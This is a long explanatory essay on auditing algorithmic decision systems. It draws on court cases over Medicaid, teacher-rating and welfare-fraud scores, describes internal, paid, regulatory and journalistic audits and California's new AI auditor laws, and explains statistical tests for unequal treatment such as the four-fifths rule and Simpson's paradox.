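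An auditor could have found the main fault before the tool went into use just by counting the usable records. Instead, finding it took years of litigation. Winmill awarded the plaintiffs $400,234.26 for their lawyers' work up to that point, far more than one person with a reduced budget could spend. In *Testimony of Ritchie Eppink* (2023), their lawyer told a US Senate committee that the families had gained access to the state's algorithms only by suing.

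When the state considered a different assessment tool, it still sought secrecy, asking the court to let it withhold the manual as the publisher required. Another federal judge refused in 2023, according to *Federal Court Rules Against Idaho Medicaid Program* (2023), a statement from the ACLU of Idaho, one of the groups representing the plaintiffs.

### A change without notice in Arkansas

Arkansas used to let nurses decide how many hours of home care a disabled person needed. In January 2016 it replaced the nurses' discretion with software that sorted people into tiers, each with a fixed number of hours. The people who sued said the change had cut their hours by an average of 43 percent, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. They said the consequences included going without food, lying in soiled clothing and a greater risk of falls, according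 to the case-law site Midpage.

The seven people who sued won on a point of procedure. Arkansas law requires an agency to give public notice of a new rule, and the Arkansas Department of Human Services had not explained in its notice for the new program that the method of assessment would change. A court issued a temporary order protecting the seven in February 2017, and the state's supreme court upheld it that November. By the department's own account, the lower court barred it in May 2018 from using the method for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly.

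None of these rulings depended on whether the software gave people the right number of hours, though it gave hundreds of people the wrong number. The Markup (2020) reported that the vendor had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, a mistake that was discovered only because the lawsuit gave the plaintiffs' side access to information about the tool. Testing the software on an invented patient with cerebral palsy, as Citron had proposed for benefits systems, would probably have revealed the mistake.

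But mistakes in the code may explain only some of the harm. The new method reduced hours for nearly half of the people in the program, according to Tech Policy Press, and Arkansas may have intended at least some of those cuts. IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* reports that the state defended the method by saying the old system invited favoritism and arbitrary decisions. An auditor could have forecast the size of the cuts and who would bear them. It was up to the state's legislature and voters to decide whether to spend less on home care, and they would have needed that forecast before January 2016.

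The ruling also left the department free to bring back the same method if it announced it properly. In *Power, Process, and Automated Decision-Making*, the law professor Ari Waldman (2019) argues that organizations bend procedural requirements to their own ends and can do the same with audits. He calls for independent testing of the model itself and a ban on any system that fails.

Arkansas's next system gives his argument some support. It was simpler, and it found 30 percent of the people in the program ineligible for any care. For many of them, the cuts took effect before they could appeal. That account comes from *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, by campaigners who fought both systems and say they had warned the state more than twenty times that cutting care before people could appeal was illegal.

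### Scores that nobody could check

Houston's school district began rating its teachers in the 2011–12 school year with EVAAS, a statistical model owned by the software company SAS. The model compared how much a teacher's students improved on standardized tests with the average improvement across the state. SAS divided the result by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, and used the resulting score to give each teacher one of five ratings. Teachers who scored below −2 were rated "well below" average. A teacher at −2.01 got a worse rating than one at −1.99, although an expert for the teachers testified that the difference meant nothing.

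The district aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. The teachers' union and nine teachers sued. According to the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas (2017), SAS treated its software as a trade secret and withheld it even from the district, which admitted that it neither audited the scores nor paid anyone else to. The teachers' expert got much more access to the code than a teacher would, but he still could not reproduce the scores.

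The district also told teachers that it could not correct one mistaken score without paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's results. Judge Stephen Smith called this a "house-of-cards fragility." A teacher would need the data behind all the other scores to verify her own.

Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over a drug test. The laboratory's samples no longer existed, so the men could not have them retested, and an appeals court held that this denied them due process. Smith thought the teachers had an even stronger argument, since a urine test is routine and academics disputed the value of EVAAS. He wrote that if a public agency cannot explain a secret score well enough to satisfy due process, the remedy is to overturn the agency's policy, and he did not order SAS to reveal its secrets.

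The district argued that the score was only one factor. Smith did not believe that a hearing officer could freely disregard it, given the district's target. The district's argument had a little more support than he allowed, because by its own figures only 20 to 25 percent of low-scoring teachers left each year. But the score could be decisive for those who left, and in letters to four teachers the district gave low scores as the reason for dismissal.

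Smith held that the teachers' due process claim could go to trial, but he did not find that any teacher's score was wrong. He rejected their other claims, including the argument that EVAAS was too poor a measure of teaching to be a rational basis for dismissal, writing that governments may use "blunt tools." Teachers therefore had a constitutional basis for seeking to check how their scores were calculated, but very little protection against a bad measure that SAS had calculated correctly.

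The two sides settled in October 2017. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on these scores, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. An audit before 2011 could have checked the calculations, but only if SAS had opened its software to the auditor. The district could have made this access a condition of the contract.

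In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the use of a secret risk score in sentencing. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting. Before sending him to prison, the judge saw a report from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that an offender will commit another crime. It rated Loomis as high risk. The company that sold COMPAS would not disclose how the program weighed its inputs, and Loomis argued that this denied him due process.

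Wisconsin's supreme court ruled against him, reasoning that he could check the answers that went into the score and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. It required future reports to warn judges that the method is secret, that nobody has tested the tool on Wisconsin's own population, and that some studies suggest it may classify minority offenders unfairly.

An audit could have tested the score on Wisconsin offenders. A warning is a poor substitute, because a judge who learns that a score may be inaccurate still does not know how inaccurate it is, or in which direction.

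The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to pick out people who might be committing fraud. SyRI combined work, tax, housing, benefits and other records, and the authorities used it in poorer neighborhoods. The government did not publish the risk model or tell people that the system had flagged them. In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the law behind SyRI because it violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting benefit fraud was a legitimate aim, but they found the system too opaque for anyone to verify that it fairly balanced that aim against privacy.

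The judges did not have to find that SyRI was inaccurate, and the government had disclosed too little for them to do so. A confidential audit might have established how often the system was right, but a family in one of the targeted neighborhoods would still not have learned that they were on a list.

### Decisions with no person involved

The European right not to be judged solely by software comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It applies to companies as well as governments, so it covers a bank that automatically refuses an online loan application. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists the exceptions: an organization may automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. When the organization relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person explain their side, contest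 the result and have a human intervene.

European regulators' guidelines say that human involvement must be more than "a token review." A caseworker who signs every order for a score of 80 or more would not meet that standard.

Two rulings by the EU's highest court have strengthened the rule. The first, in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A vendor like the one in the fraud-score example could no longer answer that the agency makes the decisions.

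The second ruling, in February 2025, concerned a mobile phone company in Austria that had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of a credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Rijo reports that organizations must now explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. If they claim a trade secret, they must submit the claim to a regulator or court and cannot just refuse to answer. This rule would have given Houston's teachers more than the general description of the method they received, though perhaps not enough to recalculate a score.

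National authorities have since applied Article 22. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, mentions a German court that ordered SCHUFA in November 2025 to explain how it calculated individual scores, and a Berlin court that upheld an order against a solar company over automated credit checks in August 2026.

Uber received the largest penalty that same month. Between 2018 and 2022, its software temporarily shut drivers' accounts when it detected signs of fraud or when customers' ratings fell too low, and permanently shut some accounts whose ratings stayed low. The complaint came from 171 French drivers, but the Dutch data protection authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for making these decisions without human involvement and for not telling drivers enough about them, according to the European Data Protection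 Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has ended the practices and appealed, and no court had given a final ruling by October.

CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention," including in permanent deactivations for low ratings. But Uber maintains that a person was always involved in permanent deactivations, according to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026). Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number covers a single year and leaves out everyone suspended on suspicion of fraud, so it is a poor guide to how many drivers the case concerns.

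Company records should settle the first dispute. If a person reviewed each case, the logs should record who did it, how long it took and how often the reviewer overruled the software. An auditor could have asked for those logs in 2018. An audit limited to accuracy might have missed the violation, because Article 22 can forbid an automatic deactivation even if the driver committed fraud. The regulators did not say in their statements how many of the drivers were innocent.

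The law behind the fine may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organizations may automate decisions. Under the proposal, a company could leave a decision entirely to software even when a person could have made it. PPC Land notes that the case against Uber would have been different under that text. Britain has already replaced its version of the article, and since February 2026 it has allowed most significant automated decisions if the organization provides safeguards.

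## What forms can an audit take, and who should carry it out?

Lawsuits exposed the faults in Idaho, Arkansas and Houston only after people had lost care or work. An auditor might have found some of these faults earlier. An auditor could be a colleague of the programmers, a consultant paid by the vendor, a government inspector or a reporter. These auditors can see different parts of a system and have different reasons to stay quiet about what they find.

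### Auditors inside the organization

Internal auditors are closest to the system. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji et al., 2020), by nine researchers, mostly at Google, gives them a procedure adapted from industries such as aerospace, where companies look for dangerous failures before a product is used.

The procedure has five stages. During scoping, the auditors ask what the product is for, whom it could harm and which of the company's own principles apply. During mapping, they find out who is responsible for each part of the product and whom its results will affect, partly by interviewing staff. They then collect artifacts, such as descriptions of the training data and the product's intended uses. During testing, they try the system on difficult cases and rate each possible failure by its likelihood and severity. Finally, in reflection, they compare the results with the company's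 principles and write a plan to deal with the faults.

If the vendor of the fraud score followed this procedure, someone would ask during scoping what a shared bank account is supposed to show. A conversation with a shelter manager could save hundreds of honest claimants from suspension. Outsiders can rarely ask such questions before a product goes on sale. Internal auditors can also examine training data and abandoned versions that the vendor would withhold from anyone else as trade secrets.

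The weakness of internal auditors is that they depend on the company for their jobs. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, left Google in the winter after it appeared, during a dispute over another paper, on the risks of large language models. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said she had resigned. Google dismissed Mitchell for what it called breaches of its rules on confidential material. The dispute was over research, not a product audit, but it would give an internal auditor reason to worry about reporting bad findings.

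Companies also seldom publish internal audits. Twitter published one after users noticed in 2020 that its photo-cropping tool seemed to favor white faces over Black ones and women over men. The company's tests confirmed this, finding a gap of 4 percentage points by race and 8 by sex, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a staff analysis of a California bill. Twitter then largely gave up automatic cropping. But users had already made the problem public, so Twitter had little to lose by admitting it.

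### Auditors the company hires

A company can also pay an outside firm to do the audit. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes the people who test advanced AI models as auditing them "on behalf of the companies that create them." The firm gets access to the system through a contract, which can also limit what the firm examines and who may read the result.

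Cathy O'Neil's consultancy, ORCAA, audited HireVue's software for scoring job applicants. In January 2021, HireVue announced that the audit had found its assessments worked as advertised. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution objected that ORCAA had examined only one use of the software, for applicants early in their careers. Anyone who wanted to read the report also had to agree not to share it. ORCAA was competent and had a reputation for being critical, but it could not prevent HireVue from making broader claims than the audit supported.

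A paid audit of the fraud score could be thorough if the agency paid for it and opened its case files to the auditor. If the vendor paid for it, the contract would probably cover only the software and leave out the agency's choices. Since 2023, employers in New York City have had to rely on audits of hiring software by paid auditors.

### Regulators and public audit offices

A regulator can demand records from an unwilling company and punish it afterward, but the process is slow. The Dutch fine against Uber came about four years after the last of the deactivations it covered. That case began with drivers' complaints, but people who aren't told that a system has ranked them lower may never know enough to complain.

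Public audit offices can begin an audit without waiting for a complaint. They check how the government spends money and whether it manages its programs properly, and they report to the legislature. The Netherlands Court of Audit used this authority in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), applying criteria it had published the year before. It asked who was responsible for each algorithm, how the agency checked the model and its data, and whether the agency protected privacy and controlled access to the computers. It considered ethical questions, including bias, throughout the audit.

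Only three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements. The six that failed included one that the police used to predict where and when crime was likely, without checking it for bias. The American mathematicians had objected to this same kind of software. Two other agencies had outsourced their algorithms without settling who was responsible for what.

The auditors chose the nine algorithms deliberately, so the failure rate of two in three does not apply to Dutch government software in general. Failing a requirement meant that the agency could not show it had the algorithm under control, but it did not prove that the algorithm had made wrong decisions. Such a finding would have been useful to an agency like Idaho's Medicaid department, which never checked how many of its budgets were too low.

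An audit office can only examine systems it knows about. When the Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed the central government in 2024, agencies reported 433 AI systems, and only about 5 percent were in the public register of algorithms. The office cannot order an agency to switch off a system, so it has to persuade ministers and members of parliament. Ministers can comment on its draft findings, and it includes their replies in the published report.

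### Five ways to investigate from outside

Researchers and journalists choose their own questions and publish what they find, but they usually have the least access. *Auditing Algorithms* (2014), by Christian Sandvig and three colleagues, describes five designs for such audits. One of its examples is American Airlines, whose booking program, which other airlines and travel agents also used, listed the company's own flights first even when they were longer or more expensive. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the airline's president told Congress that showing its own flights first was the competitive reason for building the system.

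In a code audit, the investigator reads the program. This works well if the rules are written out, as in Colorado's benefits system, where a reader could have compared the income limit for cancer patients with the law. It works less well if the program learned its rules from data, because the instructions for learning do not reveal what it learned. Sandvig and his colleagues also worried that publishing code would help people who want to cheat the system.

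A survey of users requires no access to the software. Researchers could ask a thousand claimants whether the agency had stopped their benefits and what happened next, and might hear about evictions that no technical test would detect. But people forget, and those with a grievance are more likely to answer. A survey also can't separate the software's effect from the effects of other differences between claimants. If people in shelters report more suspensions, the bank account rule may be responsible, or those people may miss more letters.

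In what the paper calls a scraping audit, a program sends thousands of requests to a website and records the answers. An investigator could look up the same insurance policy from every postal code in a state and compare the prices. This method produces a lot of evidence cheaply, but only about what the site shows to an anonymous visitor.

Fictitious accounts are better at showing causes. The investigator invents users who are identical except in one respect, much as housing investigators have long sent matched pairs of Black and white applicants to the same landlord. Suppose two invented claims for unemployment benefits differ only in whether the bank account is shared with another claimant, and the software scores them 84 and 59. Sharing an account must then cause the 25-point difference. The test would not show how many real claimants share an account, or how many of those are honest. Filing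 the invented claims without the agency's permission would also be a crime.

In a crowdsourced audit, real people run the queries or install a program that records what a website shows them. The auditor doesn't have to invent users, and the results are ones that people received. The volunteers are rarely typical, though, so an appeal on social media for suspended claimants would miss those without a phone.

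Most of these designs suit websites, which anyone can visit. A benefits agency runs its software on its own computers and the claimant sees only a letter, so an outsider usually needs a leak, a lawsuit or a public records request to examine the software.

### How journalists tested Rotterdam's fraud model

*Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) reports how journalists from Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom in the Netherlands, and the magazine *WIRED* used public records requests to investigate Rotterdam's welfare fraud score. From 2017 to 2021, the city used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by the risk that they were breaking the rules, and sent investigators to people with high scores.

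After a long negotiation with the city, the reporters obtained the model itself and the data behind it. The model was trained on the records of 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated. It used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, sex, family relationships, knowledge of Dutch and caseworkers' impressions. It combined 500 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions, to produce a score between 0 and 1.

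The reporters fed profiles into the model and changed one characteristic at a time to see how the score moved. They also changed several at once to represent recognizable kinds of people, such as a single mother short of money. The score was higher for women than for otherwise identical men, and it also went up for parents and for people who did not speak Dutch well.

This test is strong evidence about the model, because the reporters ran the city's own software. If they changed only the sex in a profile and the score rose, sex caused the rise. The test is weaker evidence about the harm, partly because changing one answer can produce a profile that fits almost no real person, such as a recent immigrant with a lifetime of Dutch addresses. It also could not establish how many innocent people the city investigated because of their scores, which would have required the investigation files.

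The city's own audit office, the Rotterdam Court of Audit, had warned in 2021 that the model could produce biased results, and the city suspended it that year. The reporters later gave the public a much more detailed account of how the model scored people, which they could do because Rotterdam was unusually open. Many other European authorities refused similar requests, and the reporters could not test their models in the same way.

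### Checking in stages

All these audits examine a system at one point in time. A government can instead give permission in stages and reduce the checking only as evidence accumulates. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot of this kind with Nolla Health software that prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions after the software has made them. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

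If the software made a mistake for 3 percent of patients, the chance of seeing no mistakes among the first 100 would be about 5 percent (0.97^100). Finding no mistakes at that stage would therefore make an error rate above 3 percent unlikely. Finding none after 500 patients would make a rate above 0.6 percent unlikely.

The weekly sample is a weaker check, useful mainly for detecting large increases in the error rate. If it contained 20 patients and the error rate were 1 percent, about four samples in five would contain no mistakes. But if a software update raised the rate to 10 percent, a sample of 20 would contain at least one mistake nearly nine times in ten.

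This approach would have stopped the fraud score early. If caseworkers had fully investigated the first 100 high-scoring claims before suspending anyone, they would have found about 40 honest claimants. The method is harder to apply when it takes years to find out whether the software was right, as with a prediction that a prisoner will commit another crime. It also depends on reviewers checking carefully. If a doctor approves each prescription in ten seconds, even bad software will have a clean record. Nolla's software can choose only from a short list of creams and gels, so mistakes in Utah's trial are unlikely to be serious.

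### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

The best evidence on whether payment corrupts auditors comes from a two-year experiment on 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran the experiment and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Some factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned an auditor at random, paid a fixed fee from a central fund and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements.

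Under the old arrangement, auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The new rules made false reports of compliance about 80 percent less likely, and the plants then reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so the result cannot be attributed to payment alone, and the repeat measurements may have mattered just as much. Pollution is also easier to measure twice than fairness. Still, there is little reason to expect a software auditor who wants next year's contract to behave much better than a pollution auditor in the same position.

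In financial auditing, by contrast, American public companies still choose and pay the accountants who examine their books. Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing in 2000 and another $27 million for other services, and collapsed the next year after hiding enormous debts. Congress responded in 2002 by forbidding auditors to sell many other services to the companies they audit, and by creating a board to register and inspect audit firms. Congress also moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers to a committee of independent directors.

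Even so, the board's inspectors found serious gaps in the evidence for 46 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2023. The board deliberately picks risky audits, so the overall rate is probably lower. But it can at least count bad audits, because accountants share detailed rules about what a good one includes. Investors can also sue an auditor who misled them, but a claimant who loses her benefits because an auditor overlooked a fault in the fraud score would have trouble proving that the auditor owed her a legal duty.

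Software auditors have few such rules. International standards exist for how companies manage AI and, since 2025, for the firms that certify them. These standards deal mostly with management, so a certificate could show that the agency has a procedure for reviewing errors without showing that six in ten suspensions were correct.

Some auditors of advanced AI models have tried to avoid payment altogether. AVERI, a nonprofit, took no compensation for its audit of Google DeepMind and refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest, but few donors are likely to pay for the audit of a county's welfare software. Auditors can also depend on a company for things other than money. When METR, another nonprofit, investigated an attack involving OpenAI's agents, it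 used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, as The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reported, and did the work with a model from the same family as one involved in the attack.

The AI company Anthropic has suggested paying evaluators with government money or from a pooled fund, so that they would not depend on any single developer. This is similar to the central fund in Gujarat, although the researchers there also chose the auditor. A company that could choose from a pool of evaluators would still have some influence.

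Outsiders who take no money face a different problem, because companies can threaten them. Many audits that scrape data or use fictitious accounts break a website's terms of service, and researchers feared prosecution for this under a vague American law against computer hacking. Sandvig and other researchers sued, and in 2020 a federal judge ruled that breaking such terms is not in itself a crime under that law. A company can still sue for breach of contract or block researchers' access. In 2021, Facebook closed the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with the help of volunteers, saying it was protecting users' privacy.

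### Yearly audits of large platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act has come closest to applying the financial audit model to algorithms. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The audit covers their duties under the act, including the duties to tell users why a post was removed and to handle their complaints. Those duties resemble the notice and chance to reply that American courts require governments to give people, so the auditor is checking whether a company's procedures for individuals work.

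The platform chooses its auditor, but the act sets limits. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audit in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterward. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments or a negative one. If the opinion is negative or includes comments, the platform has a month to adopt a report on how it will respond. The platform must publish the audit within three months of receiving it, but may remove confidential information.

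The first of these audits appeared in late 2024, and large accountancy firms carried out many of them. Regulators and researchers can now compare what auditors concluded about different platforms, which nobody could do with HireVue's report. But some duties are too vague to measure easily. An auditor can count how many complaints a platform answered on time, but the duty to reduce "systemic risks" to elections or public health has no such measure. Platforms and their auditors have had to set many of the benchmarks themselves, so a platform with modest benchmarks may get a better audit opinion than one with demanding ones.

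### California's laws on AI auditors

California decided to regulate auditors first. Neither of the two AI laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 requires anyone to have an audit, despite the title of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

AB 1405 requires the state to open a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit". The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. Auditors must tell the state which standards they use and their basis for calling their methods accurate. They do not have to pass an examination, and the register will carry a notice that listing is not an endorsement.

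The independence rules bar an auditor from examining its own work or having an interest that would impair its judgment, although reasonable payment for the audit does not count as such an interest. It may not assign anyone who held a responsible job in the audited area within the previous 12 months. People may not negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it, but they can take one the day after they finish. An earlier version of the rules would have made them wait a year. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead.

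The auditor must describe any evidence it could not get, which would help a reader judge how much the audit is worth. But the law guarantees the report only to the audited company, and the auditor has no duty to publish it or send it to the state. Members of the public can report an auditor for misconduct, though they will find that difficult without having seen the audit. An auditor accused of breaking the rules gets written notice and a chance to respond before the state removes it from the register. The claimant in the fraud-score example had less protection than this before she lost her income.

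SB 813 creates a higher rank of auditor, the "independent verification organization." The state has until January 1, 2028, to decide how an organization can qualify by showing that it knows how to assess the risks of AI systems. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) allows these organizations to charge the companies they assess market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. They must report to the legislature every year on their methods and any relevant changes in their funding, but they do not have to report their findings.

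The bill's effect on lawsuits changed the most on its way through the legislature. In April 2025, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) described it as giving civil immunity for harm caused by a certified AI system. A draft summarized in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) would have required courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Either version would have given companies a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognized standard is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but is not conclusive.

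Supporters argued that audits can't earn trust until someone establishes who is qualified to do them. The head of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, told legislators that businesses could not function without audited financial statements, according to Citizen Portal. OpenAI backed both laws. Some supporters stood to gain from the laws, such as the audit firm BABL AI, which supported AB 1405.

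The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because the field has no objective standards for judging an auditor's work, and warned that a register would encourage poor audits. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own rules while national and international standards were still developing, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported. The Chamber has a point about the register, which will list weak auditors beside good ones. But industry groups had also cited the shortage of standards and qualified auditors when they opposed AB 1405 in 2025. If the state must wait for the profession to mature before it regulates auditors, and companies need no audits until then, it is not clear who would pay for that development.

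The bigger gap is the lack of a requirement to have an audit. Legislators removed audit requirements from several earlier AI bills, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in July 2026 that no such requirement had ever become law in California. Illinois enacted one that same month, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). It requires only the largest developers of advanced AI models to have yearly independent audits and publish summaries of the findings. A state agency that buys a fraud score from a small vendor has no such duty under the Illinois law or either California law.

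## How does an auditor test whether a system treats groups unequally?

Auditors of hiring software usually start by comparing how often people of different races or sexes succeed. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the employer or its software selects. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate. Suppose a program recommends interviews for 400 of 1,000 men and 150 of 500 women. The selection rates are 40 percent and 30 percent, so the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. New York City's law on hiring software relies on this ratio.

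### The four-fifths rule

American officials have long treated an impact ratio below 0.8, or four-fifths, as a warning sign. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal ban on workplace discrimination, and other federal agencies jointly adopted this threshold in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). The EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the guidelines describes it as a "rule of thumb" that directs officials' attention to serious gaps and is "not intended as a legal definition."

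An employer with a ratio of 0.75 has not necessarily broken the law, but it normally has to show that its selection method is valid, meaning roughly that the method measures what the job requires. An employer with a ratio of 0.85 usually does not have to show this, but it may still have discriminated, and other evidence could prove it.

The ratio of selection rates is a poor test when nearly everyone passes. The EEOC gives a hypothetical example of an employer that rejects anyone with an arrest record, which excludes 10 percent of Hispanic applicants and 4 percent of white applicants. The selection rates are 90 and 96 percent, so the ratio is 0.94, which would easily pass the test. But Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be rejected, and the agencies would count that as adverse impact, their term for a substantial disadvantage to one group.

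The same problem arises with benefits software, because most claimants keep their benefits. If the agency with the fraud score suspends 1 percent of white claimants and 3 percent of Black claimants, 99 percent and 97 percent keep their benefits, a ratio of 0.98. The ratio of the suspension rates is three to one. A benefits law that copied the four-fifths rule from hiring would miss this large disparity, because 0.98 is well above the rule's threshold of 0.8.

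### Why the number of people matters

Luck can easily produce a low ratio in a small group. In another of the EEOC's examples, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants. The hiring rates are 20 and 15 percent, so the ratio is 0.75. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant in place of a white one, the Black rate would have been higher. The agencies would not assume adverse impact from these numbers alone, though they might if the gap continued for years.

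Auditors use a significance test to judge how easily luck could explain a gap. A common version divides the difference between two selection rates by the size of the differences that chance usually produces:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[ s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and s is the overall selection rate. Auditors usually look for a z of at least 1.96. If both groups had the same chance of selection, a gap at least that large in either direction would appear about one time in twenty.

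For the 1,000 men and 500 women, z is 3.8, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference in rates. If the counts are 40 of 100 men and 15 of 50 women, the rates and their ratio stay the same, but z falls to 1.2. For the EEOC's example of 80 white and 20 Black applicants, z is only 0.5.

The agencies had a reason not to rely mainly on this test, because at a small employer it often fails to confirm even a large and real difference. But Ferrara (2026) argues in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that a fixed ratio raises false alarms about small groups and misses real disparities in large ones. He proposes a test that adapts to the size of each group and also identifies the smallest disparity the auditor could have detected. If two groups have 50 members each and about 40 percent of applicants succeed, the groups' success rates must differ by roughly 19 percentage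 points before z reaches 1.96. An auditor who reports "no significant difference" among those 100 people has therefore established very little. Publishing the counts along with the ratio would let readers see this.

### The federal government's retreat from the rule

The four-fifths rule may soon have little effect on federal enforcement. In June 2026, the Justice Department concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race to even out their results. An employer can raise a low ratio by favoring applicants from the group with the lower selection rate. The guidelines let employers keep a method that produces a low ratio if they can show it is valid, but doing so takes time and money, and some employers may prefer to adjust their hiring.

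The EEOC has since sent its plan to withdraw the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The underlying statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, has not changed. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) points out that workers and state agencies can still sue over a method that disadvantages one group without a business need. Auditors can still calculate impact ratios, and cities and states can require them to.

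### How pooling hides a disparity

An auditor also has to decide which applicants to count together. Suppose two groups apply for two jobs:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job X | 60 of 100 (60%) | 120 of 300 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Job Y | 60 of 300 (20%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 0.50 |
| Both jobs together | 120 of 400 (30%) | 130 of 400 (32.5%) | 1.08 |

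Group B does much worse in both jobs but slightly better overall. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Most of group B applied for job X, which was easier to get, while most of group A applied for job Y. The pooled figures therefore reflect both how each group was treated and which job its members applied for. The EEOC's guidance avoids this problem by comparing groups within each job.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) found in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* that pooling hid disparities in real hiring software. They obtained records from the vendor pymetrics under an agreement that gave the company no power to edit or veto their work. The records cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

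Applicants to these employers play online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each employer, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The model gives every applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommends those who score above 0.5. The researchers treated all other applicants as rejected, since an employer with thousands of applications per position is unlikely to consider them.

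Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants, 56.8 percent of Hispanic applicants, 53.3 percent of Asian applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 0.90, so an auditor who pooled the data would pass the vendor. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reached the same result by pooling.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, counting adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. They found it against Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data, or 10.6 percent, and against Asian applicants in 47 of 883, or 5.3 percent. These counts are corrected for the number of tests, because testing hundreds of positions will produce some statistically significant gaps by chance. Without the correction, the counts are 136 and 75.

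The affected positions received 26 percent of all applications from Black people and 15 percent of those from Asian people. If the software had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most successful group for each of these positions, it would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people.

Grouping the positions by occupation did little to reveal this. In computer and mathematical jobs, the pooled ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, although 8 of the 48 positions showed adverse impact. The pooled ratios fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, to 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, and those figures are based on ten positions or fewer.

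The games do not ask about race, and pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model. Outside researchers funded by the company had inspected seven models and found that it constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Stanford University (2026) reports that the new study's researchers do not yet know why disparities remained. The people who later applied may have differed from those in the training data. If so, an auditor would have to keep checking the software after it was in use.

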